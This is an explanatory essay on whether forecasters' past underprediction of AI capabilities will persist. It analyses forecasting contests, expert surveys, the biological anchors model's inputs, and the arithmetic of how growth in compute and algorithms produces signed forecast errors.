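# Whether the conditions behind past AI underprediction will persist

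## What did forecasters get wrong about AI, and why might the error stop?

AI forecasters predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Some predict the date of a milestone, such as the year in which a machine will write a good high-school essay. Others predict a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI models. A forecast is an underprediction if it puts a capability too low at a given date, or its arrival too late. The size of the underprediction is measured by the signed error, which for scores is the outcome minus the forecast. If forecasters expect a score of 60% and the best model reaches 70%, the signed error is plus ten points. For dates, it is the forecast minus the outcome, so a milestone that arrives three years earlier than forecast counts as plus three.

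Several groups have collected AI forecasts that can be scored later, and on benchmarks many of the largest errors were underestimates of progress. Adjusting new forecasts towards faster progress makes sense only if whatever caused those errors still applies.

### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Entrants forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes. MATH contains competition mathematics problems with free-form answers, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise actions in video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a model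 can still recognise images altered to fool it.

When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and entrants expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual score was 50.3%, almost 38 points above the forecast. On MMLU, entrants expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tail of the probability distributions that entrants had submitted. Entrants had forecast a MATH score a little above 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time, but models reached roughly that score three years early. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than expected, while robustness to altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

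The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. The record result, from Google's Minerva model, came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Minerva's result had come out a day later, the outcome would have been about six points below the forecast instead of 38 points above it. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecaster's distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later gave a 40% chance that without this limit the MMLU outcome would have fallen within Lifland's own range, but thought the MATH outcome would very likely still have fallen outside it.

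Neither point explains away the miss. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, which worked without any cap. The MATH score reached in June 2022 was already at roughly the 75th percentile of the group's distribution for 2026, an error of years that a day's delay cannot explain.

Some forecasts were more accurate in the second year. MATH rose to 69.6% by June 2023, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt scored several sets of forecasts made in the summer of 2022. Steinhardt's own forecast had been slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU, but both results were well within the expected range. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, did about as well or a little better. Hypermind's entrants again missed MMLU by a wide margin, despite having an extra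 month of information. So one group of forecasters had largely corrected the error within a year, while progress was still very fast.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a much broader exercise between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in the fields concerned or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively, according to a summary of the institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *What did forecasters get right and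 wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gave the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
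| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events to which a good forecaster gives a 25% chance should happen one time in four, so none of the experts' three benchmark forecasts is a blunder on its own. The same advances in language models also improved all four outcomes, so anyone who misjudged those advances would have missed on all four. The table is therefore closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. Still, participants had some warning that progress could be faster than expected. Steinhardt quotes one who cited the MATH result from the Hypermind contest as a reason not to underestimate future progress. The superforecasters as a group still gave less than a 10% chance to what followed on MATH.

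The same forecasters who underpredicted AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their error. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the Forecasting Research Institute put the actual cost at $7.50. Both groups also overestimated, by a factor of thirty or more, how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

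Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Such rules do well on those questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI in particular.

### Forecasts that came out better

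An older set of forecasts looked much more accurate when it was first checked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a spring 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those contacted, 352 (21%) replied. For each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, at least 24 respondents estimated when it would become feasible. They expected 20 of the 32 to become feasible within ten years.

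Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared the researchers' answers with events up to February 2023. Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine milestones by then and that ten had happened, with a plausible range of seven to fifteen. The researchers' Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given to an event and the outcome (one if it happened, zero if not), was 0.21. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Correcting for underprediction by shortening the time to every milestone by a factor of 1.2 would have worsened the score to 0.24, and lengthening it by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.25.

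The researchers' score of 0.21 is modest, since giving every milestone the same 31% chance would have earned the same score, though that percentage was known only in hindsight. Levermore did find some skill at ordering the milestones, since one random shuffle of the dates scored a worse 0.31. But AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. The average error was near zero partly because these errors cancelled out.

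In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the same list with slightly different rulings and found a similar split, with six milestones earlier than the median forecast and six later. The errors became one-sided when the survey was repeated in the summer of 2022. On the same questions, nine milestones came earlier than the new respondents' median date and none came on time or late. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five milestones that respondents had placed between four and ten years away. Respondents also gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as playing poker at championship level.

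The median forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the two surveys. Alexander suspects that many respondents, whatever the year, give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem. Their forecasts look accurate when the problem really is that far off, but badly wrong when it is months away. On this account, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were partly lucky in when they were asked.

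A check in 2023 was also too early to test the survey's longest-range forecasts. The median date for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, was 2051. In December 2025, about 25 years before that date, a system from the company Axiom solved all 12 of that year's problems, eight of them within the exam time, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). The best human score was 110 out of 120, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). For proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, the median date was 2066. In January 2026, a forecaster predicted that AI would not get a paper into such a journal that year. Within months, as AI proved dozens of theorems, the forecaster was rescoring that prediction, according to *Hurtling through 2026*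 (2026), from the blog Planned Obsolescence.

The best evidence against a general bias comes from a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned on Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed its 69 resolved questions and found no bias overall. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. This is evidence against the view that unexpected growth in computing power caused the underprediction, but it is not decisive, because some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and train little AI.

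More recent forecasts are also mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most of the benchmarks it covered. The predictions by notable people in *2025 in AI predictions* mostly overestimated progress, though people who make bold public predictions are not a representative sample of forecasters. But *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts surveyed in late 2025 again far underestimated scores on a hard coding benchmark.

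### What makes AI improve

To judge whether the error will last, we need to know what was pushing capabilities up. A driver here is any input or process whose growth raises capabilities.

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Given the words "the capital of France is", it assigns probabilities to what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "Paris" more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, it was roughly 3 × 10²³. Because these quantities are so large, researchers count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A developer's R&D compute includes research experiments as well as training runs, but not the computing power used to serve users.

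Better methods can substitute for more compute. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method reaches last year's score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who uses ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute, or about one and a half orders of magnitude more.

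Scaling laws connect these inputs to performance. They are regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes and plotting the results. In a common form, the part of a model's prediction error that training can remove falls as a power of compute:

error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is compute, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to data. If *b* is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, every tenfold increase in compute cuts this error by about 11%, whether the developer starts from 10²² or 10²⁵ operations. According to Alexander, Google's PaLM model of April 2022 was no more sophisticated than GPT-3, but Google trained it on more powerful computers and it performed better, as the scaling laws implied. Under this formula, a developer who wants the same proportional gain every year has to multiply effective compute every year. Any part of that increase that doesn't come from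 better methods has to come from more money, chips and electricity.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For example, a model might try one algebra problem fifty times while a program checks the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to use the steps that led to correct answers. Developers used large-scale RL to produce reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models use more inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers or acts.

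Single benchmarks are poor measures of progress over long periods because the best models soon approach full marks. Two newer measures are designed to avoid this problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks to put models on one scale. It can rank a model tested only on an easy benchmark against one tested only on a hard benchmark if other models have been tested on both, because their results show how much harder the second benchmark is. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of growth on either measure.

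### The argument that the error will stop

According to this argument, forecasters underestimated AI progress because they underestimated growth in what drives it. In the years of the large misses, spending on AI training, computing power and algorithmic efficiency all grew unusually fast, text for pretraining was plentiful, and RL later added further gains. Such growth cannot continue indefinitely, since spending that multiplies every year would eventually exceed any budget. When it ends, capabilities will improve at a more ordinary pace, which forecasters are used to. They will still make mistakes, but they will overestimate progress as often as they underestimate it, so the signed error will average about zero.

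A simple model shows where the weight rests. Let *g* be the number of orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows each year, and *f* the number that forecasters expected. Let each order of magnitude add *k* points to a score, and let the forecast look *T* years ahead. Then, leaving chance aside:

signed error ≈ *k* × (*g* − *f*) × *T*

If *k* is 10 points, actual growth is one order of magnitude a year and forecasters expect half that, a two-year forecast will be 10 points too low. If actual growth falls to half an order of magnitude a year and expectations stay the same, the error disappears. But if forecasters have meanwhile learned to expect a full order of magnitude, the same slowdown leaves their forecasts 10 points too high. The error depends on the gap between actual and expected growth, so fast growth alone doesn't cause it. This fits the good forecasts of MATH in Steinhardt's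 second year.

The argument therefore needs several premises, any of which could fail.

1. **Unexpectedly fast growth in the drivers caused the misses.** There is some support for this. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected much slower growth in spending and algorithmic progress than past trends implied, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, and Steinhardt traced the gains on MMLU mainly to larger training runs. Prieto's result on computing power counts against it, and so does the habit that Alexander describes. A forecaster who names the same distance every year may go on doing so after growth slows.

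2. **The growth will end, and in all the drivers that matter.** A limit on spending would not be enough if better algorithms made up the difference, or if RL kept adding gains after the supply of fresh text had run short.

3. **Slower growth in the drivers will mean an ordinary pace in capabilities.** In the formula this requires *k* to hold roughly steady. If the abilities that AI still lacks cost more compute than earlier ones did, *k* falls, and forecasts based on past gains will be too high. AI could also take over enough of AI research to push *g* back up, and forecasts would again be too low.

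4. **Forecasters' expectations will settle close to the actual pace.** Alexander warned in 2023 against shifting forecasts to offset a supposed bias, on the ground that careful forecasters already try to allow for their own. Whether they allow for enough is an empirical matter, and it includes whether people who know a trend, and mean to extend it, actually write down the number that the trend implies.

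## Which forces caused the past misses?

A forecast of AI capability rests on two guesses, even if the forecaster spells out neither: how fast the inputs to AI will grow, and how much ability each unit of input will buy. The simple model above took the guess about ability to be correct. Suppose instead that forecasters expect each order of magnitude of effective compute to add *k′* points to a score, when it really adds *k*. Then:

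signed error ≈ [*k* × (*g* − *f*) + (*k* − *k′*) × *f*] × *T*

The part with *g* − *f* is the error from inputs that grew faster than expected, and the part with *k* − *k′* is the error from inputs that yielded more than expected. Either error can come from misread evidence, if forecasters discounted or overlooked data that already supported a higher number. The distinction matters because slower growth would end the surprises about growth, but forecasters who misread their data could keep misreading it.

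### How a compute forecast becomes a date

Most forecasters publish only a final number, which makes it hard to find out which of their guesses was wrong. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published her whole calculation in her 2020 "biological anchors" report. She used four steps to estimate when a developer would be able to afford the training compute for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world economy about as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did.

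1. Estimate how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, by analogy with biology. Some of these anchors start from the computing capacity of the human brain and vary with how far ahead the AI must plan (seconds, hours or years). The most demanding one counts all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. A weighted mix of the anchors gives a probability distribution over the compute required.
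2. For each future year, multiply the money a developer would spend on its largest training run by the number of operations that a dollar buys. This gives the training compute available.
3. Multiply by the expected gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020, which gives effective compute.
4. Read off how much of the distribution from step 1 lies below that figure. This is the probability that the required compute is affordable by that year.

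Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, with Cotra's best guesses as inputs, the biological anchors model gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model's median was therefore a little after 2050. Cotra's own overall median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

### What the audit of the inputs found

Nobody can check the final date yet, but the inputs for 2020 to 2025 are known. In 2025, John Crox used Epoch AI's measurements to publish a report card on Tom Davidson's updated version of the model. Alexander applied the report card to both versions in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the source of most of the figures below.

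| Input | Assumed yearly growth | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | about 2.2× | close to the assumption |
| Operations per dollar | about 1.3× | close to the assumption |
| Length of training runs | left out | increased |
| Training compute (product of the rows above) | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

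The assumed figures for spending and prices follow from Cotra's report. She expected a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing $1 billion in 2025, with the price of computation halving every two and a half years. The 2.8 is the assumed total divided by the assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency.

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, but it grew by 1.03. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap. Training compute accounts for the rest, largely because training runs became longer.

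By a rough calculation, this changes the date by about two decades. Alexander puts the distance left in 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude. At the assumed pace, developers would cover 2.8 of them by 2025. Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after that, doubling every two and a half years, which lowers the overall pace to about 0.35 orders of magnitude a year. The remaining 9.2 would then take 26 years, until 2051, close to the model median of 2053 that Alexander gives. At 1.03 orders of magnitude a year throughout, developers would cover all twelve by about 2032.

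Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, Hernandez and Brown (2020). They measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that this amount halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three and a half years, because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the abilities that transformative AI needs.

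That adjustment went in the wrong direction and produced just under a third of her error on algorithms. The rest came from the data, since even 1.7× is far below 3.0×. Astral Codex Ten reports that later research found the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. About two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster. He also criticised the model for treating such inputs as single fixed values, which made its forecast overconfident.

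Davidson's 2023 version moved the median from 2053 to 2043 without correcting any of these inputs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the compute required and added the effect of AI taking over tasks in AI research.

The larger shift came when Crox put newer data into Davidson's model and got a date of around 2030. Epoch AI's growth figures, which Alexander credits for the shift, account for only about half of it. In the online version of the model, faster growth alone moved the date when AI automates the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute needed for full automation, measured with 2022 algorithms, from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². Crox did this because the models of late 2024 could, by Crox's estimate, already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, more than Davidson's model implied for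 their size. This half of the shift depends on what AI can do with a given amount of compute, which is much less certain than the growth figures. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% of tasks plausible and admitted that the estimate was hard to ground in data.

### What the tournament's forecasters expected of compute

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast some of the same inputs two years after Cotra, and did worse on most of them. The median superforecaster expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times as much and outside the group's 90% range. Cotra's revised figure for 2025, 3.8 × 10¹⁸, was only slightly too low. The tournament asked about the retail price of a chip at its release, while Cotra allowed for large buyers' discounts. Hadshar thinks this difference explains most of the gap between the two forecasts.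 But some participants also worked from outdated prices, so they predicted that computation would cost more in the future than it already did.

Superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. OpenAI had probably spent about $50 million on GPT-4 by August 2022, two months before the forecasts closed, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Forecasters could not have known this at the time.

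The superforecasters' long-range forecast is harder to excuse. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years from 2024, which puts the largest training run of 2050 at about $300 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. That cost is eleven times the superforecasters' figure for 2024 and two fifths of what Cotra expected for 2025.

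The superforecasters' range for annual growth in spending was 6% to 11%, while Epoch AI's range, based on the historical trend, was 34% to 91%. The superforecasters were right that the trend could not last until 2050. At 91% a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $60 million in 2024 to more than a thousand trillion dollars by 2050, about ten times the size of today's world economy. However, they mistakenly expected the slowdown to start at once.

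The teams explained why they expected this in written rationales, which Hadshar quotes. One team observed that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. Another checked a well-known trend that OpenAI had published in 2018. For the trend to continue, someone would have had to spend between $200 million and $1.5 billion on an experiment by 2021, yet GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google.

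Several forecasts cited Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind. DeepMind had found that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team concluded that a shortage of text would keep the next models small, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla.

The teams had real evidence that spending had paused, and they understandably mistook the pause for the end of the trend.

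The tournament's participants had a trend for algorithmic progress but chose not to extend it. Researchers had made training on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, 44 times more efficient in seven years. One team calculated that the same pace would bring the gain to 382-fold by 2024. The median forecast was lower because many participants assumed that progress would slow. One team argued that such fast growth usually falls back towards the average. Better data on algorithms came out only in December 2022, after the tournament had closed. Still, extending the trend was a good rule in general, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that even the participants' pooled forecasts did not beat it across the questions with known answers.

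### Why the benchmark forecasts missed

Faster growth in inputs explains much less of the largest benchmark miss. Hypermind's entrants made their forecasts about ten months before the MATH result of June 2022. If they had assumed Cotra's growth rate for effective compute, developers would have had about 2.5 times as much effective compute by then as the entrants expected. Steinhardt estimated that moving from Minerva to GPT-4, which was probably larger and better trained, was worth about six points on MATH. The comparison is loose because scores don't rise evenly with compute, but an unexpected factor of 2.5 is unlikely to explain most of a 38-point surprise.

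How Google used its compute probably mattered more. It trained Minerva on scientific papers and other technical writing, had it work through problems step by step, and took the most common answer from many attempts. So when Steinhardt prepared new forecasts in July 2022, he asked how much more technical writing developers could find and whether other easy improvements remained.

Entrants had reason to allow for something like Minerva, even though nobody could have predicted it in detail. When the entrants made their forecasts, researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, with simple methods, so the record of 6.9% was a poor guide to what a serious attempt would achieve. A reader of Steinhardt's first review pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The best score on LAMBADA had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

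Other misses are clearer cases of misread evidence. In July 2022, Steinhardt calculated that combining the published methods behind Minerva and Chinchilla would give 74.2% on MMLU. Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was then 72.5%, and Steinhardt said publicly that this looked too low, weeks before the forecasts closed. In the tournament's opening stage, at about the time Minerva reached 50% on MATH, the superforecasters likewise gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because the experts had already heard of Minerva.

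Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were good, but the reasoning behind them was only partly right. The best MATH score rose by about 18 points, and Steinhardt attributed about eight of these to training a model on its own step-by-step solutions. Steinhardt had expected step-by-step reasoning to produce gains of that size, but through better ways of using it after training. Steinhardt had also forgotten that larger models would be trained on more data, which lowered the forecast, and had overlooked the possibility that the next record-holder would train on less mathematical text than Minerva, as it did, which raised the forecast. Larger errors can offset each other and leave only a small one, so accurate forecasts are weak evidence that forecasters understood what was driving progress.

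### How much each cause explains

Growth in inputs explains all of the error that can be measured so far in Cotra's forecast, if algorithmic efficiency counts as an input. If only physical compute counts, faster growth explains about a quarter of the error, and the ability that compute produced explains the other three quarters. The choice is a matter of classification, because researchers can count dollars and chips directly but infer algorithmic efficiency from results. When a model does better than its compute would suggest, they attribute the difference to better algorithms. So "algorithms improved faster than expected" and "each operation produced more ability than expected" can describe the same observation.

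The Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed fits this stricter reading. Its forecasters overestimated computing power and underestimated benchmark scores, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Some of the computing questions were about the performance per dollar of the best AI chips. But superforecasters in 2022 underestimated a very similar quantity, so forecasters have not consistently erred in one direction on hardware. Prieto also found no obvious common cause among the ten biggest misses.

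For the 2022 tournament, Hadshar's comparison separates the superforecasters' doubts about growth in inputs such as spending and algorithmic progress from their doubts about what the resulting compute would achieve. Using their own low forecasts for these inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2070, and Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a similar model that estimates the compute required from scaling laws, gives 53%. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Part of the difference comes from a demanding definition, which requires world output to exceed its previous record by 15% in a single year. But they gave only a 13% chance to AI that could cheaply replace human labour, still far below either model's estimate. Low expectations for spending and algorithms therefore explain only part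 of their scepticism. They also doubted that so much compute would produce such an AI, and it may take decades to find out whether they were right.

The first premise of the argument that the error will stop is therefore weaker than it seemed. Spending and chip prices, the inputs with the most obvious limits, grew about as fast as Cotra assumed. If she had predicted the growth of training compute perfectly, about three quarters of her error would have remained.

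## If progress slows, does underprediction disappear?

Simple arithmetic can test whether forecasts would stop being too low if growth in effective compute slowed, even before we know what caused the past misses or whether growth will slow.

### Five possible futures

Take a past in which effective compute grew by 1.0 orders of magnitude a year while forecasters expected 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, though they are close to those in the audit of Cotra's model (1.03 and 0.56). The signed error was +0.4 a year, so each year developers' effective compute grew about 2.5 times as much as forecast. Things could go on from there in at least five ways:

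| Future | Actual growth | Expected growth | Error after one year | Error after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Growth slows, forecasters don't adapt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecasters adapt, then growth slows | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Forecasters adapt, growth continues | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecasters adapt, then growth speeds up | 1.4 | 1.0 | +0.4 | +2.0 |

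As in the simple model above, the pace of progress alone does not determine whether forecasters predict too little or too much. Slower growth removes the underprediction only if forecasters still expect 0.6 when the slowdown comes, which would mean that years of errors had not changed their expectations.

Forecasters can also learn the true growth rate and still predict too low. If they know that growth has been 1.0 but expect it to drop to 0.6 at once, and it stays at 1.0, their error is again +0.4 a year. The superforecasters of 2022 made this mistake about spending on training runs.

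A wrong growth rate costs more the further ahead a forecast looks. After one year, an error of 0.4 orders of magnitude is a factor of 2.5. After five years it has grown to 2.0 orders of magnitude, a factor of 100. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the general rule for the costs of technologies. In the symbols used earlier, with the error counted in orders of magnitude:

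error = *T* × (*g* − *f*) + the sum of *T* yearly shocks

A shock is the amount by which one year's growth differs from the long-run rate. Shocks partly cancel, so their typical sum over *T* years grows only with the square root of *T*, while the error from a wrong rate grows in proportion to *T*. Farmer and Lafond tested the rule on the historical costs of 53 technologies, forecasting from each past year by extending the average of the previous five yearly changes. In the simplest version of their formula, the wrongly estimated rate accounts for a sixth of the mean squared error one year ahead, half at five years and four fifths at twenty.

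This makes short-range forecasts a poor test of whether a bias has disappeared. Suppose that shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that forecasters still expect 0.6 when the true rate is 1.0. Their one-year forecasts will be too low about 84% of the time, so in roughly one year in six they will look unbiased or too bullish. Their five-year forecasts will be too low about 99% of the time, but nobody can score those for five years.

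Forecasters can overpredict when growth slows and they keep expecting the old rate, as happened with British productivity. Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* describes how the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, kept predicting a return to the pre-2008 growth rate. Growth never returned to that rate, so successive five-year forecasts were too high. A method that quickly replaced the old trend with one estimated from the latest data would have cut the typical error by two thirds. But forecasters who adapt quickly can mistake a pause for the end of a trend, as some teams in the 2022 tournament did.

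### Luck or a lost driver

"Growth this fast can't last" can be a claim about luck or a claim about causes, and the two need different evidence.

The claim about luck relies on regression to the mean. A measurement reflects both a lasting value and chance. When the result is extreme, chance has usually contributed in that direction, and it is unlikely to contribute as much next time. A patient with a very high blood-pressure reading will therefore tend to have a lower one later, even without treatment. If AI's fast years were partly a run of lucky discoveries, growth would slow even without any of its drivers running out.

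The causal claim is that a past driver of capability growth, such as unused text or room to increase spending, is gone. If so, the earlier growth was not due to chance, and it will not return unless something replaces that driver.

Pritchett and Summers (2013), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, made a statistical claim and a causal claim about China's economy. For the statistical claim, they compared growth in up to 142 countries across successive decades. A country that grew one percentage point faster than another in one decade typically grew only about 0.3 points faster in the next. Income per person in China grew by 9.74% a year from 2000 to 2010. The usual pattern implied growth of 3.89% a year for the two decades after 2013, and an economy of $20 trillion in 2033 instead of $60 trillion. They made this calculation without identifying any obstacle to Chinese growth. They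 also claimed that an authoritarian government with wide discretion over businesses makes a sudden drop in growth more likely. Comparing growth rates between decades could not have established this causal claim.

AI has only one history, so a forecaster has to decide which average its growth should return to. *Scientific Misunderstanding*, a 2026 commentary, gives the example of a male student who would be expected to gain or lose weight depending on whether he is compared with all students or only with men. The compute needed for AI to reach a fixed level of performance fell by about two thirds a year between 2020 and 2025. Most of the costs that Farmer and Lafond collected fell by less than 10% a year, but the cost of transistors fell by about 39% and that of DNA sequencing by about 57%. A forecaster who compares AI with plastics will therefore expect a much sharper slowdown than one who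 compares it with transistors.

Repeated measurement gives a better test. *Designing National Forest Inventories for Accurate Estimation of Soil Carbon Change* (2026) applied this test to 51 plots where researchers had measured the soil three times. If the plots that changed most in the first interval also changed most in the second, the change was probably real, because chance would not have produced the largest changes in the same plots twice.

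AI progress passes a rough version of this test. METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year. If the early growth had been luck, it would more likely have slowed than sped up.

Luck better explains the size of particular misses. People analyse the largest errors, which are usually the largest partly by chance. Much of the 38-point miss on MATH, for example, came from the timing of one result. An error that large would probably have shrunk the next year even if forecasters had learned nothing.

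Another claim in the same post is that progress will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. While RL's share is small, developers can expand it much faster than their total compute by moving compute from other uses. Past growth rates cannot confirm or refute this causal claim. Testing it requires figures on how much compute RL already uses, and evidence on how capabilities respond when RL can no longer grow faster than total compute.

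### When new drivers take over

Even if one driver runs out, total growth may continue because another may replace it. Kurzweil made an early version of this argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that a method such as shrinking transistors produces exponential growth until its potential is exhausted, and then a fundamentally different method takes over. Each method follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Together, successive S-curves can look like one continuous exponential.

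Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) suggests that commercial incentives, rather than luck, bring in a replacement approach when one is needed. As long as scaling up language models works, AI companies have little reason to risk money on other approaches. If scaling stopped working, they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, and growth would then resume from where it had stopped.

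If that is right, examining the drivers one by one will make forecasts too low. In AI Prospects' *The Bypass Principle* (2025), Eric Drexler observes that existing obstacles are "concrete and obvious in a way that alternatives are not." Drexler was writing mainly about how organisations will adopt AI, but the point also applies to research. An analyst can calculate when text or money will run out, but cannot put a date on a method that nobody has yet tried at scale.

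Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew a warning from the same picture. They modelled capability as a product of *k* S-curves:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) × σ(*x* − 2α) × … × σ(*x* − *k*α)

Here *x* is time, σ is a curve that rises from zero to one, and α is the interval between the midpoints of successive curves. Each curve grows exponentially long before its midpoint and is almost flat long after it. The overall growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude, is therefore roughly proportional to the number of curves that have not reached their midpoints. If no technologies are added, growth slows in steps. For example, with three technologies that each add a third of an order of magnitude a year, growth runs at 1.0, then 0.67, then 0.33, and then stops. To keep growth at 1.0, researchers have to add a new technology each time an old one levels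 off.

Ge and colleagues then fitted S-curves to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. A single curve had its midpoint in June 2025, so on this fit the slowdown had already begun. When they gave base models and reasoning separate curves, the midpoints fell in November 2024 and June 2026. They presented the results as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and said they were not attempting a rigorous forecast.

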